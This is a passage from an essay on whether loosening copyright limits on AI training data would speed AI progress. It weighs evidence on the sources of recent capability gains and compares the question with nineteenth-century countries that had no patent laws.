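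For general ability, the substitutes probably matter more, at least until frontier developers run short of text.

In English, models lose almost no measured general ability when developers exclude only the sites that opted out. They lose a modest amount when developers exclude everything without an open licence, at least in training runs small enough for the open text to suffice. The losses are larger in Norwegian and, less certainly, in medicine, where fewer independent sources cover the same ground. A change in the law could therefore improve a model for Norwegian schools or hospitals without visibly changing the scores used to rank frontier models.

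Even the Norwegian effect is large only for a team that trains a model from scratch. It is small for one that builds on an existing model, as most small developers now do. Looser rules would help a national project most if, like the Swiss one, it wanted a model free of other developers' undisclosed data.

Nobody appears to have published a matched pair of training runs at frontier scale, or even within a factor of a thousand of it. The companies that could afford one have little reason to share the result. Rights holders could charge more if protected text proved to matter a great deal, and the companies would lose an argument for looser rules if it proved not to matter. Outsiders learned the results of Meta's test only because authors had sued the company.

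## Where capability gains since 2024 have come from

There is no such experiment at frontier scale, so the next best evidence is what has made frontier models better. If recent gains came mostly from things copyright does not restrict, making more text available for training would have added little to them.

Developers can improve AI models by spending more compute on pretraining, finding better algorithms, applying reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers, paying experts to write training material, generating text with existing models, or using AI to do parts of the research. Only scaling up pretraining requires much more of other people's writing, about ten times the text for a hundred times the compute.

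### What each method needs

Algorithmic progress means getting the same result from less compute, for example through a new network design, a better schedule for adjusting the parameters or a stricter filter for web pages. Some researchers argue that most of this progress is progress in data, because so much of it comes from choosing better pages. But filtering only selects from text the developer already has.

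In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a problem, such as a maths question or a program with a bug, and has it write many attempts. A program checks each attempt against the known answer, or runs the repaired code to see whether it works. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. This method requires a reliable check but no example solutions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this method alone raised its R1-Zero model's score from 15.6% to 71% on AIME, a hard American maths competition for school students. However, R1-Zero started from a model that DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

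The scarce inputs are therefore problems, checkers and "environments", software settings where a model can act and receive a score. Anthropic runs thousands of these environments, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 of data that Anthropic published in December. Copyright gives this material only limited protection. A textbook publisher may own the wording of an exercise, but nobody owns a numerical answer such as 17, and a developer can reword the exercise or write a new one. Ross did lose its case over post-training material, but partly because it could have written its own questions.

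Developers also pay mathematicians, doctors and programmers to write problems, worked solutions and guides for marking answers. Analysts put the leading developers' spending on human-made data in the billions of dollars, far more than any publisher has received for a licence. Developers normally acquire the rights to this data by contract, so a change in copyright law would not make it cheaper.

Models can generate new text or rework existing text. A developer might have a model solve a million problems and keep only the solutions that reach the right answer, which takes compute but no new human writing. It might also have a model turn web pages into questions and answers, which still requires a supply of good pages. Weaker copyright limits would help with this second method if they let developers use textbooks or journals as source material.

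### How researchers divide up the gains

Dividing progress among its causes requires a single way to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes how to separate the effect of compute from that of everything else by matching each frontier model's score to its training compute and fitting a statistical model to the data. In principle, comparing models released in the same month with different amounts of compute shows the effect of compute, and comparing models with equal compute released a year apart shows the effect of everything else, which Epoch AI calls better software.

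Training compute accounts for roughly 64% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, and better methods for roughly 36%, based on the growth rates used earlier (fivefold a year for compute and 2.5-fold for methods).

Estimates that split capability gains between compute and software are fragile. "Software" is whatever compute fails to explain, so it combines algorithms with reinforcement learning, expert data and better filtering. Frontier developers also use more compute nearly every year, so the effect of compute is hard to separate from the effect of time, and the result depends heavily on the few models that depart from the trend.

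According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and often far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 in 2025. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the lower compute use of Anthropic's models to algorithmic progress, which he thinks now accounts for most of the growth in capability. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, generated data and reinforcement learning all use it.

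By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal run of 10^26 operations needs about 16 trillion tokens, roughly a sixth of the usable text on the public web. A developer using the same compute to train a smaller, cheaper model on five times as many tokens per parameter would need about 37 trillion. If the formula holds at this scale, Anthropic could have built these models without running short of general text.

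The timing of the gains also suggests that text was not the main cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long the tasks take skilled people, and that length began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, and with developers' heavier use of reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove the cause, and other things also changed in 2024.

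Another possibility is that scaling up reinforcement learning gave a one-off boost. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written in 2025, argued that compute for reinforcement learning had grown quickly and nearly equaled compute for pretraining by Grok 4. Once the two were equal, compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total compute, and the lasting effect would be to move the longer trend forward by less than a year. Progress in 2026 has not slowed as that argument would suggest, though AI help with research may have replaced reinforcement learning as a source of faster progress.

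### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, the two leading American developers argued publicly about loss, the measure used in the scaling calculations. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared limits on how fast AI advances. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.88 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.5, meaning that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among six or seven equally likely tokens. Pachocki argued that other techniques are "mostly *harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text.

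In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published losses of 13 OpenAI base models, which have finished pretraining but not post-training. The losses were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

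Those figures can support opposite explanations of progress, depending on the years compared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. From GPT-5.3 onwards, pretraining improved quickly again.

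Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied with Anthropic's own figures. Pretraining loss "does not depend on the second stage of training" (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), so it cannot measure what reinforcement learning adds. His best evidence is a set of models with nearly identical loss but very different ability. The scores below use Anthropic's version of the ECI, and the individual figures come from 机器之心.

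| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*The two companies measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable.*

OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while their loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made mainly by pretraining a larger model, had clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit on loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

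In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much of open-weight models' gains came from better text prediction. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he measured the base model's loss on recent web text, code and other writing that none of them could have seen in training. He then fitted a line predicting a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. Of two models with the same loss, the one released a year later was predicted to score 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the gains came from something other than better prediction, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

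Ivanov's model explains 90% of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code. He is unsure whether the result carries over to the strongest closed models. His sample contains only reasoning models, so it misses the first jump from ordinary models to reasoning ones, such as from GPT-4o to o1. The sample therefore probably understates how much progress since 2024 came from outside pretraining.

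The gap between loss and capability reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but capability indexes showed no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a lightly reviewed note, three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that gets more out of a long chain of working can score higher with little change in loss. If they are right, this is another source of progress that needs no new text.

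### What this does to estimates from loss

The scaling formula's estimates of delays and gains in months assumed that models improve only through growth in pretraining compute. Other improvements also raise capability, which shortens any delay. Better training methods alone reduce a delay to 64% of the original figure. If Ivanov's 52% holds at the frontier, pretraining as a whole supplies only 48% of capability gains, which reduces the remaining delay to 48% of its length. Together, the two corrections reduce the delay to about 31% of the original figure.

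A developer that loses half its text would then fall behind by 12 days instead of 1.3 months. A developer with a quarter of its optimal data would gain about five weeks from a reform that doubled its supply, instead of 3.7 months. Ivanov's confidence interval for that five-week gain is 18 days to a month and a half.

These corrections assume that the contributions of pretraining and later stages add up. They might instead multiply, with a better base model making every later stage more effective. In that case, the corrections are too large.

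Loss can also be a misleading measure of which data are valuable, because it is averaged over whatever text the developer holds back for testing. OpenAI's sample comes from its own code, so a thousand cardiology textbooks might make a model much better at cardiology and hardly change its loss on that sample. A small change in average loss may be good evidence that a specialist collection does little for general ability, but it is weak evidence that the collection is worthless.

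### AI help with research

The newest source of progress is AI itself, which writes code, runs experiments and analyses results for the people building the next model. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

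METR's estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, or about 38% of the present pace. The remaining 62% would come from everything that drove progress before, plus some other new factors.

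The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, in an effort it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single upward step in the spring of 2026, with no change in pace before or after. The internal models that METR saw make that reading hard to sustain.

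To use AI in its research, a developer needs capable models, a lot of compute, and its own code and records of past experiments. Copyright doesn't keep any of these from the developer. AI help with research also makes any one-off release of text less valuable, because the same data saves half as many months when the field improves twice as fast.

This evidence mainly covers what METR calls "well-specified tasks". Capability indexes lean towards problems with clear answers, which reinforcement learning can also train on. Copyrighted novels, histories and journalism might improve a model's prose or judgement without raising its score on such an index much. So the evidence on sources of progress is strongest for the abilities where copyrighted text is least likely to matter.

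### What pretraining still supplies

Pachocki's side of the argument has a good deal in its favour. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge. Post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the software around it, called a harness, lets it apply the knowledge to a task. On this view, a model cannot easily find an idea by trial and error if the idea was absent from its pretraining data.

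DeepSeek's results fit that description. R1-Zero reached 71% on AIME after reinforcement learning on a very large base model. DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a much smaller base model from Alibaba, with 32 billion parameters, and that model reached only 47%. The two runs differed in other ways, but the gap would be expected if the quality of the base model determines how far reinforcement learning can go. Kaplan also accepts part of this. He calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

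Pretraining has also regained importance in 2026, though the GPT-4o and o3 figures could have made it look unimportant in 2025. Three successive Anthropic models up to February 2025 had a loss of 0.279, while Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, had a loss of 0.237. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225 and scored 6.9 points higher on Anthropic's index.

Neither company has explained how much of the fall in loss came from new data. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI improved suddenly because it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. That explanation doesn't require new training text. Congress did not change the Copyright Act in this period, although Alsup's ruling in June 2025 may have made developers more willing to buy and scan books. Pretraining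 progress therefore sped up sharply under roughly the rules that a reform would loosen.

The better argument for looser rules is about the next few years. If compute keeps growing, developers will need new kinds of data from video, private archives and specialist fields as public text runs short. Copyright restricts some of these sources much more than others.

Video contains a lot of untranscribed speech and shows how objects and people move. Films, lectures and home recordings are under copyright, so a general permission to train would remove one legal obstacle. The platforms' terms of service and technical barriers would remain, and Google, which owns YouTube, would keep an advantage that no change in copyright law could give its rivals. Private archives, such as hospital records, would stay closed whatever copyright law allowed.

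Copyright reform would matter most for specialist publishing. Journals, textbooks, technical standards and professional manuals are valuable, copyrighted and often available to anyone who pays. They could improve models both as pretraining text and as a source of problems for reinforcement learning, since textbook chapters usually end with exercises and papers report results that a model can try to predict. The Apertus team's experiments with medical sites hint at a small and uncertain effect of this kind. A frontier developer that can buy the books and pay their authors to write new problems would gain less from reform than its spending on experts might suggest.

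### Distillation and catching up

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the clearest case of data that speeds up followers without advancing the frontier. In the same January 2025 paper, DeepSeek used R1, its finished reasoning model, to produce about 800,000 training examples, many of them worked solutions, and trained six smaller models on them. One, built on a 32-billion-parameter base model, scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%. Reinforcement learning had brought the same base model to 47%.

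The smaller model made most of its gains in one step because R1 had already done the compute-intensive search for good solutions. A frontier developer can copy a stronger model only if it has an unreleased one of its own. It can use that model to make a cheaper product, but it has to build the stronger model first. A follower can continue with reinforcement learning after distillation and perhaps overtake its teacher, but from then on it needs the same compute, training problems and research as the leaders.

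Distillation therefore narrows gaps more easily than it creates new leaders. Ivanov's figures fit this, since the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year in the reasoning era, compared with 16.6 in Epoch AI's trend for the whole frontier. But his figures are only loosely relevant because he did not record which models had learned from others' outputs.

Copyright has little bearing on whether a company may distil a stronger model, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. US law protects only works with a human author, so a chatbot's answers generally have no copyright. The obstacles are developers' terms of service and the risk that they close the company's accounts. Distillation also passes on some of what the stronger model learned from protected books, without the company copying those books. A small developer under a strict copyright rule can therefore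 use a stronger model's answers in place of some of the protected works it may not use.

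## Innovation in countries without patent laws

AI is too new for us to have decades of evidence on how it develops under weak intellectual property rights. A rough substitute is evidence from the nineteenth century, when a few European countries industrialised without patents. Economists have compared their inventions with those of their neighbours. If innovation did well in the countries without patents, weaker copyright limits might help AI somewhat too, provided that patents and copyright are similar enough for the comparison to hold.

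A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, now usually 20 years from the application. In return, the inventor must publish how the invention works. The patent applies even to a rival who had the same idea independently. Copyright lasts much longer but is narrower, because it doesn't cover ideas. If a chemist patents a way of making margarine, nobody else may make margarine that way. If she only writes a book about it, others may not copy the book, but they may read it and use her method.

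### Switzerland, the Netherlands and Denmark

Switzerland had no patents until 1888, when it adopted a rudimentary system, and no full system until 1907. In the Netherlands, free traders who saw patents as protectionist had them abolished in 1869, and the country did not reintroduce them until 1912. Denmark offered little protection before its first proper patent law in 1894.

Eric Schiff's *Industrialization without national patents* (1971) covers 57 years without patents in Switzerland and 43 in the Netherlands. Techdirt, a technology blog often critical of patents, reports in *Discussions On The Abolition Of Patents In The UK, France, Germany* (2013) that Schiff found both countries did fairly well and became centres of certain industries. Swiss firms developed milk chocolate, bouillon and baby food in this period, and Dutch firms built up the margarine and light bulb industries. The Netherlands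 stopped granting patents in 1869, so nobody could hold a Dutch patent on Thomas Edison's 1879 lamp.

Margarine is the best-known case. The chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès patented it in France in 1869 and, thinking the patent protected him, explained the process to two Dutch firms, Jurgens and Van den Bergh. They began manufacturing it in 1871 and owed him nothing under Dutch law. Van den Bergh later found a way to improve margarine's taste and kept it secret. Jurgens tried chemical analysis and sought information from its rival's workers, but still had not worked out the method in 1905.

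So the Dutch industry began by copying a foreign invention freely, and one of its firms then protected its own improvement without a patent.

In the 1880s Switzerland's chemical and textile industries, two of the country's largest, opposed a patent law because it would restrict their use of processes developed abroad. The first Swiss law covered only inventions that a physical model could represent, which left out dyes and chemical processes. Germany then put diplomatic pressure on Switzerland until it passed a new patent act in 1907, according to Legal Anthology's *The Economics of the International Patent System*, a summary of a 1951 book by the economist Edith Penrose.

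Economists like to study countries without patent laws because they come close to natural experiments, in which a rule differs between places for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Comparing countries is usually misleading, since a country with many inventors may pass strong patent laws at their request. The economist Petra Moser, whose world's fair studies supply most of the evidence on patentless countries, argues that this was much less of a problem around 1850. Governments had adopted patent laws haphazardly, often following their rulers' allegiances, and industries had not yet learned to lobby over them. Patenting abroad was also prohibitively expensive, so inventors depended on the law at home. In 1851, protection ranged from none in Switzerland and Denmark to 15 years in Bavaria, Belgium and the Netherlands.

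*150 Years of Patent Protection* (Lerner, 2000) found that wealthier countries and democracies were more likely to have patent systems. Wealth and political institutions could affect innovation by themselves, so patent laws may not fully explain differences in innovation between countries with and without them.

### Counting inventions without counting patents

Economists usually measure innovation by counting patents, which doesn't work for a country that grants none. In *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, Moser (2005) instead used records of close to 15,000 innovations from the catalogues of two world's fairs, London's Crystal Palace exhibition of 1851 and Philadelphia's Centennial Exhibition of 1876. A typical entry gives the exhibitor's name, home town and a short description of the exhibit, such as a "universal self-adjusting cultivator" from Woodbridge in England. Moser assigned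 each exhibit to an industry and a country.

Exhibits are a reasonable stand-in for innovations because countries screened them. Applicants had to tell a local committee what was new and important about their product, and national committees then checked the local selections. Fewer than a third of applicants got in. At the fair, international juries of six to twelve professors, business people and other experts judged every exhibit on novelty and usefulness. At the Crystal Palace, they gave their highest medal to 1% of exhibits and some kind of award to 31%. Unlike patent counts, exhibits include innovations whose inventors chose not to patent them or could not.

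Moser (2003), a working paper with the same title, gives the fullest account of the method and the numbers. It compares 12 Northern European countries in 1851 and 10 in 1876. At the 1851 fair in London's Crystal Palace, Switzerland had 110 exhibits per million inhabitants, second only to Belgium's 117 when the host country, Britain, is excluded. Denmark had 37, about the middle of the range. The correlation between the length of a country's patents and its exhibits per head (where 1 is a perfect positive relationship and 0 is none) was 0.16 in London and −0.05 for both fairs together.

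Countries without patent laws also did well on quality, as measured by prizes. *Patent Laws and Innovation* (Moser 2012), a survey of the historical research, reports that 43% of Swiss exhibits in London won a prize, against an average of 35% across countries. In Philadelphia, seven years after abolishing patents, the Netherlands won prizes for 86% of its exhibits. This was the highest share of any country, and the average was 46%.

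Moser found no evidence that patent laws raised the level of innovation, which is weaker than evidence that they made no difference. Countries without patents sent fewer exhibits in total, and the gap disappeared only after she adjusted for population and for being the host. All the countries without patents were small, so the data can hardly separate the effect of having no patents from the effect of being small. Her thousands of exhibits also came from only 22 observations of countries. Four of these were of countries without patents, and two of the four were of Switzerland. A sample this small could easily miss a sizeable effect in either direction.

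### Where inventors went

The evidence on the direction of innovation is much stronger. At the Crystal Palace, scientific instruments, including watches, barometers and lenses, made up 27% of Swiss exhibits and 23% of Danish ones. Bavaria was next with 14%, and Britain, the most industrialised country, had 8%. Moser found no statistically significant difference between how Swiss and Danish exhibits were spread across industries, even though Switzerland is landlocked and mountainous and Denmark is mostly surrounded by sea.

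She then estimated each industry's share of exhibits with and without patent laws, allowing for population and income per head.

| Industry and fair | Countries without patent laws | Countries with patent laws |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific instruments, 1851 | 28% | 8% |
| Scientific instruments, 1876 | 19% | 6% |
| Food processing, 1851 | 2% | 4% |
| Food processing, 1876 | about 25% | nearly 16% |

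Countries without patents also had smaller shares in machinery.

Moser's explanation is secrecy. An inventor without a patent has to rely on rivals being unable to copy the product, which works better for some products than for others. Anyone who bought a new machine could take it apart, but 12 industry experts tried and failed to reconstruct the watch springs of the Swiss inventor F. Lutz. Watchmakers in the Vallée de Joux who shared the secret of a mechanism for striking the minutes agreed to take no apprentices, and they kept that agreement from 1823 to 1840. Without patents, inventors therefore have a reason to move out of machinery and into watches, optical instruments or food.

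The Dutch case looks like the cleanest test, because the same country had patents at the 1851 fair and none at the 1876 fair. Food processing rose from 11% of Dutch exhibits to about 37% between the two. This increase, which economists often cite, probably overstates the effect of abolishing patents, because processed food was a growing industry everywhere. In countries that kept their patents, its share rose from 4% to nearly 16%. The Dutch share gained 26 percentage points and the others' about 12, so perhaps half of the Dutch shift was the general trend. Proportionally, the Dutch share grew a little less than the others', by a factor of 3.4 compared with about four.

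### Most inventors did not use patents

Moser's second study, *Innovation without Patents* (2012), helps explain why abolishing patents did so little visible harm. Moser checked which of more than 8,000 British and American exhibits at fairs between 1851 and 1915 had patents. Of the British exhibits in 1851, 89% did not.

Britain's slow, expensive patent system does not seem to fully explain why inventors patented so few exhibits. Official fees there were about $37,000 in 2000 dollars, but American inventors, who paid $618 and could apply by post, still patented only 15% of their exhibits. They also tended to use and avoid patents in the same industries as the British. In Britain, inventors patented fewer than 5% of chemical exhibits, 8% in food processing and 10% in scientific instruments, compared with 20% in manufacturing machinery. Prize-winning exhibits were only a little more likely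 to be patented than ordinary ones, at 15%.

Chemistry provides a test of the secrecy explanation. In the 1850s nobody could analyse a dye well enough to copy it. The periodic table, published in 1869, was part of a series of advances that made chemical products much easier to reverse-engineer. American inventors patented none of their chemical exhibits in 1851, 5% in 1876, 19% in 1893 and 20% in 1915. In manufacturing machinery, which had always been easy to copy, the rate stayed between 44% and 49%. Chemical inventors seem to have turned to patents when secrecy no longer protected their products.

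If nine in ten inventions were unpatented in a country that offered patents, abolishing patents could change the rewards for only a minority of inventions.

### Objections to the world's fair evidence

Committees may have chosen exhibits for national pride, and host countries were certainly overrepresented. Britain had 383 exhibits per million people in 1851, and American machines took up three-quarters of Machinery Hall in Philadelphia. Moser controls for the host country and studies the direction of innovation by comparing each industry's share of a country's exhibits, which does not depend on the total number. The British organisers also rationed floor space by how important they thought each country was, but countries could request more, as the United States did successfully.

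Fear of copying is a more troublesome source of bias because it would produce the pattern Moser found. A Swiss engineer with an unpatented machine had more reason to stay away from a fair than a British engineer with a patent, so the exhibits could understate how much machinery the Swiss invented. Moser replies that few inventors stayed away. Before a Swiss exhibition in Zurich, some exhibitors threatened to withdraw unless the country adopted a patent law, but only about 50 of 5,000 did. At the Crystal Palace, a cheap registration scheme against piracy was available, but only 500 of 13,750 exhibitors used it. Others showed their products and left the machinery at home. Drewsen & Sons, a Danish firm, exhibited glazed paper instead of the machine that glazed it. This practice could distort the classification of innovations, though not the count, since a new machine could enter the data as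 paper. I suspect it explains some of the shortage of machinery, but I find it hard to believe that it accounts for a threefold difference in scientific instruments.

Geography is another possible explanation, since long mountain winters supposedly suited the Swiss to watchmaking. Moser points out that the mountains had always been there, but Switzerland became a leading centre only in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. In the years before that, the authorities in the Jura were retraining unemployed watchmakers for other trades. This timing counts against the geographical explanation, but the absence of patents cannot account for it by itself either, since Swiss patent law did not change then.

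Exhibit counts are also a poor measure of how important the inventions were. A steam engine and a new soup each count as one, and the medals correct for this only roughly.

The most important objection for AI is that small countries could rely on inventions made elsewhere. Moser accepts much of this objection. She thinks the freedom to copy foreign inventions legally made up for weaker incentives to invent at home, and Schiff also believed that Switzerland and the Netherlands had benefited greatly from foreign technology. Swiss inventors may also have had stronger incentives than Swiss law alone provided, because they took out a surprisingly large number of patents per head in other countries, according to Legal Anthology's summary of Penrose. This seems to conflict with Moser's point that foreign patents were too expensive to matter, but costs and discrimination against foreigners fell later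 in the century, so the two claims may describe different decades.

Donges and Selgert (2021) avoid comparing small countries with large ones by studying German territories that had to adopt Prussia's patent law, under which officials granted patents sparingly. After the change, these territories produced significantly more world's fair exhibits, which they attribute to stronger competition and freer diffusion of knowledge. This goes further than Moser's work, since it suggests that weaker patents can increase innovation and not only redirect it.

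MacLeod and Nuvolari surveyed patent systems during early industrialisation and found no consensus among historians on whether these systems helped invention at all.

### A hundred and fifty years of patent reforms

Three countries without patent laws are too few to support firm conclusions, so *Patent Protection and Innovation Over 150 Years* (Lerner, 2002) studied changes in patent law instead. Lerner used patent manuals and official journals to identify 177 significant changes between 1852 and 1998 in 51 of the 60 countries with the largest economies. About 64% strengthened protection, for example by lengthening patents or extending them to chemicals and medicines. Another 24% weakened it, and the rest did some of each.

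Domestic patent counts would be misleading, because a reform that makes patents more attractive will bring in more applications even if nobody invents anything new. Lerner therefore relied mainly on the patents that a country's residents applied for in Britain, whose own policy changed little. He measured the change in these applications from two years before each reform to two years after, then subtracted the growth expected if they had risen at the same rate as an index of ten countries with long records.

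After countries strengthened patent protection, their residents' applications fell relative to the index, both in Britain and at home. Foreigners' applications in the reforming countries rose, which suggests that people noticed the reforms Lerner studied. The reforms seem to have made these countries better places to own a patent without making their residents more inventive. When countries weakened protection, residents' applications at home changed little.

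Lerner's patent counts do not measure how good the inventions are, and two years is a short time for a research programme to produce anything, though he found similar results over longer periods. Governments may also have chosen to reform when innovation was already changing. He used a statistical technique to allow for this, but describes it as only a partial answer.

The estimated effect also differed between rich and poor countries. In a country with about three-quarters of the income per head of the world's richest, strengthening patent protection led to 636 more patent applications in Britain than weakening it or changing it ambiguously. In a country with a quarter of the richest country's income, it made no difference. The first figure is suspiciously large, since the average country in the sample filed 739 applications in Britain in the year of its reform, and the same analysis of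 domestic applications found no clear pattern. But economic theory predicts a difference of this kind. A less advanced country can progress by adopting what others have invented, so it has less need of rights that reward inventing than a more advanced country, which has less to adopt.

### Rights over outputs and rights over inputs

The evidence from countries without patent laws does not apply directly to AI, because copyright in training data mostly affects a developer in the opposite way that patent law affects an inventor. A patent protects what an inventor produces, while copyright in training data belongs to someone else and restricts what the developer uses. When the Netherlands abolished patents, Dutch inventors lost part of their reward but, surprisingly, seemed to go on inventing. Weakening copyright limits on training data would leave the developer's own reward alone and make one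 of its materials easier to get. Writers and publishers would lose part of their reward.

Patents can also restrict inputs, because inventors build on each other's work. Economic models going back to Suzanne Scotchmer's work around 1990 show that strong rights for the first inventor can discourage the second. Moser's *Patents and Innovation in Economic History* gives the example of Elias Howe, who patented an improvement in sewing machines in 1846. The patent was broad enough to cover most machines worth selling, and after a court upheld it he collected $25 on each one, about a fifth of the average price. Other patent owners sued too, and by the mid-1850s production had come to a halt. Howe's patent legally limited an input that other firms needed to make better sewing machines, as copyright does for AI developers.

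Abolishing patents cut inventors' rewards but also freed their inputs, and the world's fair data show only the net effect. If that effect was about zero and the loss of rewards did some harm, the freer inputs must have done some good. This is a sound argument, and the best one, for treating the patentless countries as evidence in favour of looser copyright. But the benefit would have been only as large as the harm it offset, and that harm was probably small, since 89% of British exhibits were unpatented.

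Copyright also covers much more material than patents did. Inventors had to apply and pay for a patent, and they usually didn't, so most nineteenth-century inventions were free to anyone who could work out how to copy them. Copyright covers almost every web page. A general permission to train would therefore free much more material than the Dutch abolition of patents did.

Weakening copyright on training data would be a smaller change than abolishing patents, because copyright blocks less. Elias Howe's competitors could not make a marketable sewing machine without using his patented idea, whereas a developer that is not allowed to copy one cardiology textbook can usually find the same facts elsewhere, as Fan and colleagues' work on opted-out websites suggests. Copyright blocks competitors as Howe's patent did only where a few owners control nearly everything written on a subject.

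### Catching up and moving the frontier

The Swiss and Dutch gained from copying because others were ahead of them, whereas a leading country has nobody to copy from. Mège-Mouriès had already invented margarine, and German chemists had already developed many of the processes that Swiss dye makers wanted to use.

The closest AI equivalent to copying a foreign invention is rebuilding a competitor's model from its published research, or distilling it by training a new model on its outputs. Copyright in books and websites prevents neither, though a competitor's terms of service may forbid distillation. AI developers therefore already have most of the freedom that helped Switzerland. Permission to train on novels would be a different kind of freedom, because it wouldn't let developers copy a better AI system.

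Even followers with full legal access to a technology need time to build on it. After the First World War, the US government licensed German chemical patents to American firms, but patenting by Americans in those fields took eight or nine years to rise.

Some of the patentless countries' work was at the frontier, so they were not mere imitators. Swiss watchmakers made springs that foreign experts could not reproduce, and the Dutch won prizes in 1876 from international juries looking for novelty. But these countries led in such fields by keeping their own methods secret, which has nothing to do with freer access to other people's material. Their record is good evidence that a country can lead without strong rights over its outputs, but it doesn't show what happens when a leader gets more inputs.

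Exhibits per million people measure how many new things a country produced, while the question about frontier AI is how soon the best system reaches a given level. A country could send many good exhibits to a fair without changing the date of any major advance, so the fair data can't be used to estimate how many months sooner frontier AI would advance under weaker copyright limits.

A large AI developer can train abroad, so national law also constrains it less than it constrained a Swiss watchmaker in 1851, who could hardly use French patent law instead of his own.

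### Direction more than rate

Moser found that inventors without patent protection move to fields where they don't need it, and this is the finding that carries over best to training data. By analogy, if copyright law made some material hard to get, developers might move to work that uses other material. Under a strict permission rule, they would probably put more effort into programming, problems with checkable answers and subjects that government documents cover well. Looser rules would make it easier to work on medicine, law and literature, where publishers own more of the material a model needs.

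Kandpal and colleagues' experiments with openly licensed text fit this, since their models were good at programming and weak on everyday common sense. But this is only an analogy, because the watchmakers responded to what they could earn, while a developer would be responding to the cost of its materials, which Moser did not study.

The history of secrecy also gives some idea of how the owners of text might respond to weaker rights. Inventors without patents hid their methods, and they seem to have become more open once the law protected them. Moser reports in the survey that as American chemists turned to patents after 1876, the geographical concentration of chemical innovation fell by more than 70%, compared with about 25% for manufacturing machinery. The location of chemical production hardly changed, so she suggests that inventors with patents were more willing to share what they knew.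 Publishers that lost the legal power to refuse AI training might similarly put their text behind logins. Their incentive to do so is weaker than the chemists' incentive to keep secrets, since patents, unlike copyright, oblige their owners to publish.

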